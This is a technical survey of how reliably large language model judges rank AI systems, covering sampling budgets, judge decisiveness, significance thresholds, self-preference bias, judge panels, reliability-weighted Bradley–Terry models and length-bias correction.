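A designer who can afford a fixed number of comparisons should spread them over many prompts, as the results of Gao and colleagues showed. The reason is that comparisons on the same prompt share a response. If a system happens to write a bad answer, it will probably lose to every opponent on that prompt, so the fifth loss tells us little that the first didn't. With $K$ prompts and $m$ comparisons of the system on each, the variance of its average result is roughly

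$$\frac{V_p}{K} + \frac{V_e}{Km},$$

where $V_p$ is the variance between prompts and $V_e$ is the remaining noise in single comparisons. A fixed budget fixes $Km$, so only a larger $K$ can reduce the total. If $V_p$ and $V_e$ are equal, spreading 1,000 comparisons over 200 prompts instead of 1,000 makes the standard error 1.7 times as large. With 50 prompts, it is 3.2 times as large.

The same argument applies to asking a judge for its verdict repeatedly. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges rate the responses of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5, three times each. Using the measured variances, Anand calculated the best way to allocate several budgets, and in every case it was better to ask for each rating only once.

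When there are no more suitable prompts, each system can answer the existing ones several times, which averages out the luck in a single answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which this lowered the minimum detectable effect (the smallest difference that a test can reliably distinguish from noise) from 13.2% to 7.5%. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

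### Agreement on close pairs

Because easy pairs can make a judge's tau look high, Gao and colleagues also calculated tau on close pairs only. A pair counts if it meets two conditions:

- The systems' Arena ratings differ by no more than a threshold $u$.
- The 95% intervals of those ratings don't overlap, so the human order is fairly certain.

If the judge orders $C_u$ of these pairs correctly and reverses $D_u$, then without ties

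$$\tau_u = \frac{C_u - D_u}{C_u + D_u}.$$

Suppose five systems have ratings of 1250 (A), 1235 (B), 1200 (C), 1192 (D) and 1100 (E), each ±5, and the judge ranks them B, A, D, C, E. The pair C and D doesn't count because their intervals overlap.

| Threshold $u$ | Pairs in the right order | Reversed pairs | $\tau_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 40 points | 1 (B–C) | 1 (A–B) | 0 |
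| 20 points | 0 | 1 (A–B) | −1 |

In the real data on 18 systems, agreement fell sharply for almost every judge and kind of verdict as the threshold got smaller. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau was 0.25 lower for systems whose ratings differed by about 40 points or less, which is roughly the gap between Qwen1.5-72B and GPT-4-0314. A drop of 0.25 means the share of pairs in the right order falls by 12.5 percentage points, for example from 87.5% to 75%.

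A 40-point lead on Arena corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, so we would expect some of this drop from noise alone. Suppose a judge picks the worse response 35% of the time, regardless of which system wrote the better one. If it compares two systems 40 points apart on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, it has about an 83% chance of ordering them correctly. For a 100-point lead, the chance is 99%. The estimates for close pairs are also rough, because a low threshold leaves few of the 153 pairs that 18 systems make. All 18 were separately released chatbots, so the results don't show how well judges rank checkpoints of one model.

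Some prompts are much better than others at separating systems of similar quality. Anand calculated how much of the variation in judges' scores came from differences between systems, first for all the systems and then for only the ten current frontier models. Anand had "screened" one set of prompts, keeping only those on which five trial systems got very different scores.

| Prompts | All systems | Ten frontier models |
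|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Screened prompts | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The screened prompts separated systems of widely varying quality well but were nearly useless for separating the best ones. Arena-Hard did much better, although this result comes from only 17 of its 500 prompts. Someone who wants to rank the best systems should therefore test candidate prompts on systems of that level.

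### Judges that exaggerate gaps

Many judges in *JuStRank* exaggerated the differences between systems, whereas the calculations so far assumed that a judge's errors make systems look closer than they are. When humans preferred one system to another in about 80% of battles, Llama-3.1-405B often gave the preferred system a win rate above 90%.

The curve that Gera and colleagues used to correct their bias scores for this decisiveness also measures it. It is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution with two equal parameters:

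$$F(x;\alpha) = \frac{\int_0^x t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}\,dt}{\int_0^1 t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}\,dt}.$$

Here $x$ is the human win rate and $F(x;\alpha)$ is the win rate predicted for the judge. With $\alpha = 1$ the curve is a straight line, so the judge neither exaggerates nor understates gaps. A larger $\alpha$ bends the curve into an S shape that pushes win rates towards 0% and 100%, while an $\alpha$ below 1 pulls them towards 50%. A human win rate of 50% gives a predicted win rate of 50% for any $\alpha$. Each judge's $\alpha$ is the value that minimizes the total distance between the curve and the judge's actual win rates, with more weight on win rates far from 50%.

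| Human win rate | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

When $\alpha$ is a whole number, the curve also gives the chance that a system wins a majority of $2\alpha - 1$ independent votes, if each vote goes to it with probability $x$. A judge with $\alpha = 3$ gives the same win rates as asking five people about every prompt and counting only the majority's choice. So wider gaps can simply mean that the judge makes fewer random errors than a single voter.

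Gera and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause, since the human votes came from many people with different preferences. Another is that judges recognize strong systems by superficial signs and favor them too consistently. The data aren't enough to tell which matters more. The wider gap that Chiang and colleagues' experts saw between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B corresponds to an $\alpha$ between 1.5 and 2. Many judges had a much higher $\alpha$, although one pair of systems is weak evidence.

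| Judge | $\alpha$ | Kendall's tau with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verbal grade | 5.49 | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, verbal grade | 4.76 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, 0–100 rating | 4.33 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, verbal grade | 3.90 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o, comparison with anchor | 3.07 | 0.809 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (reward model) | 1.84 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes-or-no probability | 0.60 | 0.741 |

LLM judges were usually most decisive with verbal grades and least decisive with yes-or-no probabilities. This may be partly because the win rates leave out tied prompts. Verbal grades tie unless the judge detects a fairly large difference, so the prompts that remain may be those where the stronger system's advantage is clearest.

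Across the 48 judge set-ups, $\alpha$ had a correlation of 0.55 with tau, so more decisive judges tended to rank systems better. Making a judge more decisive would not necessarily improve its ranking, though. The most decisive set-up was GPT-4o giving verbal grades, but GPT-4o ranked systems better when it compared responses with the anchor's. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was much less decisive than GPT-4o in either set-up, yet had a higher tau than both.

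Wider gaps reduce the number of prompts needed. A judge with $\alpha = 3$ turns a human win rate of 55% into 59%, and its interval excludes 50% after about 110 battles instead of 384. This is an advantage only if the judge favors the right system, because a wider gap in favor of the wrong one also leads to a wrong conclusion sooner.

Exaggeration is more harmful when the size of the gap matters. A company might pay twice the cost of its current system for one that wins 73% of the time but not for one that wins 60%, and a judge with $\alpha = 5$ reports 73% when people would say 60%. A high tau doesn't rule this out. When Gera and colleagues ranked systems with a Bradley–Terry model in *JuStRank*, the correlation between tau and the mean squared difference between a judge's win rates and the human ones was only −0.19.

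*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) uses an LLM to improve the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code. A human rater and an LLM judge each preferred the improved version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. But the judge scored the two versions 2.8 times as far apart as the human did, mainly because they disagreed about how bad the original output was. With only one human rater, it isn't clear whose scores were more accurate. The paper recommends checking the size of a judge's score gaps against human ratings, as well as its ranking.

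### The smallest gap worth trusting

Some studies from 2026 state how large a difference must be to be credible. Sheverev and colleagues showed people 112 pairs of answers without revealing which systems wrote them or how Gemini scored them. People chose a winner in 61 pairs.

| Gap between Gemini's scores (0–10 scale) | Pairs with a human winner | Gemini agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 22 | 50% |
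| 2 to 4 points | 10 | 90% |
| 4 points or more | 29 | 100% |

Agreement over all 112 pairs was highest, at 77%, when the team treated gaps of up to one point as ties. The team concludes that the judge's resolution is about one point, and advises against ranking one system above another when their scores are within one to two points of each other.

This advice is too strict for system averages, because the experiment measured gaps between single answers. Averaging over 98 questions cancels much of the noise in single scores, which is why the same paper could treat a 0.29 difference between averages as real. The human votes do show that a one-point gap on a single answer means little.

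Anand's threshold is for system averages and includes an error that the bootstrap over prompts misses. Judges differ in which systems they favor, and a judge's preference for a system stays the same however many prompts it sees. For a single judge, the smallest gap that counts as significant is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{a}{K} + b\right)},$$

where $a$ combines everything that averages out over prompts and $b$ is the variance of the judges' preferences for particular systems. On MT-Bench's prompts, this is 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale with 30 prompts and 0.54 with 80. With unlimited prompts it would still be about 0.47. Across the four sets of prompts, the threshold ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points at their usual sizes. Bootstrapping only the prompts gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

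Pairwise comparisons have a similar limit. In a smaller test, four judges compared systems' responses against GPT-4o-mini's, seeing each pair in both orders. The smallest significant difference between two systems' win rates was 19.1 percentage points with 30 prompts, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and 37 were smaller than the significance threshold for the usual number of prompts. Anand also found 17 improvements on MT-Bench, all below that benchmark's threshold. Their median was 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale.

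These thresholds are demanding because they require that the result would probably hold with another judge. A smaller improvement can still be real. The nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one. The six current models disagreed less, so the thresholds for ratings would be lower with only those six. The thresholds may also be too high for comparing two versions of the same model, because the versions often share a style that a judge will like or dislike in both.

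But the gap between neighboring systems at the top of a leaderboard can be smaller than any of these thresholds. Among the ten best systems in Anand's data, it averaged 0.010 to 0.013 points on the 0–5 scale. A single judge would put two systems this close in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

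## What happens to the ranking when the judge changes or several judges are combined?

A developer without human labels can check a judge's ranking by repeating the comparison with another company's judge. Han and Kim tested how useful this check is, using Arena battles from 2025 that already had human votes. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the judges' instructions and the analysis code before collecting the results. Each of their five judges saw every pair of responses in both orders. If a judge picked a different system each time, or called either comparison a tie, its verdict counted as a tie.

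Earlier studies, including those by Gera and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, suggested that judges can disagree with people about many single responses and still rank systems much as people do. On this basis, Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. Tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

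Haiku put 2 of the 36 system pairs in the wrong order and Luna put 15 in the wrong order, so replacing Haiku with Luna reverses at least 13 pairs. A single system can also move several places. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

A judge's consistency can be measured without any votes, but it didn't identify the best judges. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent, giving the same result in 89% of battles when the order of the responses changed, but it ranked the systems less well than Haiku, which was consistent in 83%. Luna was the least consistent, at 79%, so this check may help to reject a bad judge.

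Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so Han and Kim can't tell whether its poor result comes from the model or from this setting. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.78. That is still below the threshold of 0.8, but the gap is smaller than the change in tau from swapping the order of one pair of systems.

### Does a second judge make the result more reliable?

Han and Kim studied this with the three cheap judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna, which come from different companies. Voters had a statistically significant preference in 23 of the study's 33 system pairs. A single judge reached a conclusion about a pair if its preference was significant. Two judges together reached a conclusion only if both had significant preferences for the same system.

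| Judge or judges | Conclusions on the 23 pairs | Conclusions that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Single judges' conclusions were right 80% of the time on average, and those of two judges 90%. This confirmed the prediction that a second judge helps, but only someone who had started with Luna would have benefited. Adding Haiku removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions. For someone who had started with Haiku, adding Luna would have lost 15 correct conclusions without removing the only wrong one, which all three judges reached.

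A developer without votes wouldn't know which of these situations applied. If two judges often disagree, at least one must differ from the voters, but the developer can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If they agree, they may both be right or share a bias.

### How many verdicts does each judge need?

Han and Kim also measured how many battles each judge needed to identify the system that voters preferred. They used 23 pairs of systems where the voters' win rate was at least 10 percentage points from 50%. For each pair, they repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 battles at random and checked which system came out ahead. The table shows how many pairs needed each sample size for the result to match the voters' overall choice in at least 95% of draws.

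| Source of verdicts | 25 battles | 50 battles | 100 battles | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

These samples are small because the right system only has to be ahead, even if its lead is not significant. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than people needed votes, so where they shared the voters' preference, their verdicts were less noisy than single votes. The other three judges never settled on the voters' choice for many pairs, because the win rates from their verdicts were close to 50% or favored the other system. The choice of judge therefore mattered more than the number of verdicts. Verdicts were also cheap, as all the judging in the study cost about $157.

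### Which companies' systems did each judge favor?

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge favored a company's systems than voters did. A tie counts as half a win.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
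| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite each favored their own company's systems. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna strongly favored Anthropic's systems over those of its developer, OpenAI.

Flash-Lite produced one of the two best rankings even though it favored its own company more than any other judge. This is probably because voters had also put the systems from Google and OpenAI in the first four places and Anthropic's in the last three. By favoring Google and OpenAI, Flash-Lite and Haiku mostly exaggerated gaps that voters already saw, which doesn't change the order. Luna favored the three systems that voters liked least, which made its ranking much worse. Flash-Lite's preference could have a similar effect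 in a test where Google's systems were slightly worse than their rivals.

The study has other weaknesses besides its small number of systems. Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say this was because they didn't open another hosting account. They also tested replication only between cheap judges, so two larger models from different companies might confirm each other's results more reliably. The benefit of a second judge might also have disappeared if Luna had been allowed to reason.

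### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own responses, and family preference is its bias towards those of other models from the same developer. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. At that rate, if human voters chose a system's responses in 40% of battles, the system would choose them in 68% when acting as the judge.

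One possible cause of self-preference is that judges recognize their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of people and other models better than chance. When further training changed this ability, self-preference rose and fell with it. Another possible cause is that a judge may prefer text it would have been likely to write itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave similarly to them, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove the problem.

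Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that scores its own answers higher may be right that they are better. The common method subtracts the average score a judge gives other models' responses from the average it gives its own. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this method and proposes using "gold judgments" to measure the responses' actual quality, then counting only the part of the gap that quality doesn't explain. Some judges exaggerate every gap between systems, and the correction has to allow for this too, as Gera and colleagues did when they measured system bias.

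*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical method that accounts for response quality and for differences in how judges and people use rating scales. Even with these adjustments, a comparison of nine judges with expert human annotators found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses and those of related models.

Judges' preference for models like themselves may be small for some judges and tasks. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Haiku's low scores for Anthropic's systems also show that not every judge favors its own family.

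### A medical example

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by comparing how different judges rank the same answers, since all judges should rank a better answer higher. Eight judges ranked eight unlabelled answers to medical questions, including answers from their own model families. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did (95% interval 1.23 to 1.31).

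Judges still favored their own answers when given a detailed rubric. The effect was 1.22 places with the rubric and 1.26 when they ranked by overall quality. Qwen 3.8 27B was an exception. Its effect without the rubric was only 0.16 places, which could be due to chance.

A shift of more than one place out of eight is large for a leaderboard. If every system in the test also serves as a judge, averaging their rankings gives each system one favorable vote, and these votes partly cancel out. With a single judge, only the judge's own family gets the advantage.

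But the design can't show which judges are right. If only one model family was trained on a new treatment guideline, its judges will correctly prefer its answers. The paper suggests that related models may also share writing styles, reasoning patterns or ideas about what makes an answer good. Awuni and colleagues cite research that uses questions with checkable answers to help distinguish harmful self-preference from cases in which a family's responses really are better.

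### What agreement among judges shows

According to Han and Kim's summary, the Arena study had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The study looked at single battles and didn't examine how the judges would rank systems.

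Han and Kim found something similar in the 2,351 battles for which their three cheap judges each picked a winner. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent.

Such figures don't prove that the judges share a bias, because voters sometimes choose the response that most people would like less. Suppose they do so in 25% of battles, and three unbiased judges each pick the more popular response 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each judge then disagrees with the voter in 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of battles. If these disagreements were independent, all three judges would disagree with the voter in 0.30³ = 2.7% of battles. But in this example they all disagree in 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 18.3% of battles, and in nearly all of those the voter chose the less popular response.

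Han and Kim think that unusual votes explain much of their result, since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which of two systems was better overall. The Arena figure shows that agreement among twelve judges is a poor guide to what a particular person will prefer. But if each battle had only one vote, the figure may also reflect unusual votes, so it doesn't show that twelve judges are wrong 39% of the time when they agree.

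### The case for a panel

A panel of judges can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three judges is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families, and their panel did better than single large judges on six datasets. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, argues that comparing a panel with the average judge makes panels look good, because a panel dilutes the errors of its weaker members. He compared a panel with its best member and measured how independent its members were.

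Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families. The main tests used short texts that 100 people had each labeled. In two of the three datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The most common human label counted as correct.

To measure independence, Kohli recorded for each judge which items it got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. If $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is their average correlation, the number of effective votes is

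$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

Nine judges provide nine effective votes if their errors are independent ($\bar{\phi} = 0$) and one if their errors are identical ($\bar{\phi} = 1$). On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At this correlation, two judges that each err on 30% of items both err on about 17% of items, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

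| Average correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

At the observed correlation, going from five judges to nine adds almost nothing. The number of effective votes was similar on other tasks, including a sample of 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
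|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI-MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| ChaosNLI-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| ChaosNLI-AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (response pairs) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. But Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best judge, which someone without labels can't do. The nine judges' average accuracy on the first dataset was 67.5%, so the panel, at 72.0%, still did better than the expected result of choosing a judge at random. This is consistent with Verga and colleagues' case for panels.

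Judges from different companies were still correlated. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, and having the judges reason before answering reduced it to 1.94. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

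Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli calculated that unanimous verdicts from independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of this correlation arises because any judge is more likely to err on an ambiguous item. Kohli took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. To account for ambiguity, he grouped items by human disagreement. Differences between the groups explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting on the first dataset, or about 14% with finer groups. But items that are hard for models may be easy for people, so these figures could understate the effect of difficulty.

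### What a panel does to a ranking

Kohli's experiment concerns single items. A panel can also reduce bias for or against a system, but only where the judges' biases differ. In the invented example below, system A beats system B on 53% of prompts. The first row shows results from three judges with different biases. In the second row, all three also share an extra 5-point bias against A.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
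|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different biases | 44% | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| With a shared bias added | 39% | 50% | 52% | 47% |

Averaging the judges ranks A first in the first row and B first in the second. The judges differ by the same amounts in both rows, so their disagreement does not reveal the bias they share.

This also limits what we can learn from differences between judges. In Anand's calculation, the smallest significant gap for a single judge with unlimited MT-Bench prompts was about 0.47 points. Averaging four judges would halve this to about 0.24, because the gap comes from preferences that differ between judges. The calculation doesn't include preferences that all the judges share.

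Where judges' biases differ, a panel need not cost more than a single judge. Artificial Analysis has one of three judges decide each comparison. If that judge is chosen at random, a system's expected win rate is the average of its win rates under the three judges, just as it would be if all three decided every comparison. The result is noisier than if all three did, but the savings can pay for more prompts.

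In Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, which was better than three of the individual judges but worse than Haiku and Flash-Lite. The panel wasn't very diverse, since three of the five judges were Anthropic models.

### Giving better judges more weight

A simple average treats all judges as equally good. Several recent methods instead estimate each judge's reliability from the verdicts themselves, without human labels. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one parameter per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

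$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of system $i$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly judge $k$ responds to differences in strength. If $\gamma_k$ is close to zero, the judge chooses almost at random. If every $\gamma_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Doubling all the $\gamma_k$ and halving all the strengths would give the same probabilities, so the method fixes the scale by requiring the $\gamma_k$ to multiply to 1. It also requires the strengths to add up to zero.

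The table gives four of the values the method estimated for a mixed group of eight judges, and what they imply for two systems whose strengths differ by 0.5.

| Judge | $\gamma_k$ | Chance of preferring the stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.046 | 51% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.447 | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.872 | 72% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 3.511 | 85% |

The method estimates the strengths and the $\gamma_k$ together by maximizing the probability of the recorded verdicts. At the maximum, every system $i$ satisfies

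$$\sum_k \gamma_k \sum_{j \neq i}\big(w_{ijk} - n_{ijk}\,\sigma(\gamma_k(s_i - s_j))\big) = 0,$$

where $n_{ijk}$ is the number of times judge $k$ compared $i$ with $j$ and $w_{ijk}$ is the number of times it preferred $i$. The ordinary model matches each system's actual and predicted wins. This one matches them after multiplying each judge's wins by $\gamma_k$, so a win counts about 76 times as much if it comes from Kimi K2 as if it comes from the DeepSeek model.

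Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten judges compare 20 systems from early Chatbot Arena data. When the judges were weighted, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human one, compared with 0.9699 when all the judges counted equally. For 20 systems, the squared differences in rank therefore add up to 6 instead of 40. GPT-4 came first in the weighted ranking but third in the unweighted one, behind two Claude models.

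The improvement at the top is less certain than it looks. In the weighted ranking, the strengths of GPT-4 and the two Claude models were 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, each with an interval of about ±0.21. A high correlation was also easier to reach because the 20 systems varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B.

Another test used six judges the team considered weak and two it considered strong. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference came from the same weighted method, fitted to all the available data, which gave that method an advantage.

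*Who can we trust?* uses nearly the same model, except that it divides the difference in strength by a judge's parameter instead of multiplying, and uses the judges' probabilities instead of their choices. It reports that this method ranks texts consistently better than plain averaging does. The judges that received more weight tended to be those whose preferences formed fewer cycles, so the method favors consistent judges, even though their judgments can be consistently wrong.

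### When most judges share an error

Xu, Tan and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent once the model has accounted for the systems' strengths and each judge's $\gamma_k$. Since every $\gamma_k$ is positive, the model also requires all judges to prefer the same system in any pair and to differ only in how strongly. If most judges share an error, the estimated strengths will follow the majority, and the model will treat a judge that disagrees as noisy.

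*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses to a coding task. One judge is a coding expert and the other two are generalists. The numbers are each judge's own Bradley–Terry scores.

| | A: correct but terse | B: polished, with a fatal bug | C: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
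| Each generalist | −0.50 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Average of all three | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while the two generalists each do so 15% of the time. If all three judges make equally many comparisons, A wins 31% of them, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Changing the $\gamma_k$ can't fix this disagreement either, because a model with positive $\gamma_k$ can't represent an expert who prefers A and generalists who prefer B.

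Yu and colleagues therefore add a second term:

$$\log\frac{p_{kij}}{1-p_{kij}} = \gamma_k(\mu_i - \mu_j) + u_k(v_i - v_j).$$

On the left, $p_{kij}$ is the chance that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$. The first term on the right describes how the judge responds to the consensus scores $\mu$. The second describes a pattern of disagreement. Here $v_i$ is response $i$'s position on some other quality, such as correctness as opposed to polish, and $u_k$ is how much judge $k$ favors that quality. The full method allows several such patterns.

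In the coding example, this model correctly shows a systematic disagreement between the expert, who prefers A, and the generalists, who prefer B. But its consensus ranking still puts B first, and someone still has to decide whose preference matters for the task.

The extra term helped in a simulation with six judges that were reliable on mathematics and three that were reliable on coding. The method recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for a model with only the $\gamma_k$ and none for a plain Bradley–Terry model. On real Chatbot Arena comparisons, it correctly predicted 65% of held-out verdicts, compared with 58% for both simpler models. This accuracy measures how well the method describes the judges, not whether the judges agree with people.

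It can also reveal judges that are unusual in more than one way. In the Chatbot Arena data, GLM-4.5-Air responded very strongly to the consensus but also had very large disagreements with it. A method that used only $\gamma_k$ might have given this judge a lot of weight.

Yu and colleagues also tested how the rankings change when a large share of the verdicts has the same bias. They added a source that always favored a fixed group of systems and made about as many comparisons as all the original judges together. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's rankings before and after they added this source.

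| Dataset | With disagreement term | With $\gamma_k$ only | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Xu, Tan and colleagues' own data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The method with the disagreement term preserved the original ranking best on the first three datasets, but it preserved much of that ranking only on UltraFeedback. On the last dataset, all three methods produced rankings closer to the reverse of the original than to the original. Yu and colleagues warn that severe coordinated bias can distort the consensus, and they recommend using their method to diagnose disagreement between judges, not to certify a ranking.

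## Can a judge's bias be removed without human labels?

Many judges prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared summaries of articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. The winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers.

Regression adjustment tries to subtract such a preference by calculation, without collecting any human votes. It models each verdict as depending on the strengths of the two systems and on nuisance features, which are features that shouldn't count as quality. Length, formatting, position and a shared developer are common choices. For responses $a$ and $b$, with $a$ shown first, a simple version is

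$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big),$$

where $x$ is the feature, $c$ is how much the judge likes it, and $\kappa$ is the advantage of appearing first. If $c$ is 0.5 per 100 words, a response that is 200 words longer than an equally good one wins 73% of the time instead of 50%. After fitting the model, the designer ignores $c$ and $\kappa$ and ranks by $\theta$ alone.

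Each judge needs its own coefficients. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in three of them but not in the fourth, Skywork.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The first well-known case is the length correction that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval in 2024. For system $m$, anchor $b$ and prompt $x$, their model is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

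The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so a very large length difference counts little more than a large one. The last term allows for prompts on which the anchor does unusually well or badly. The corrected win rate is the average predicted win probability over all prompts, with the length term set to zero.

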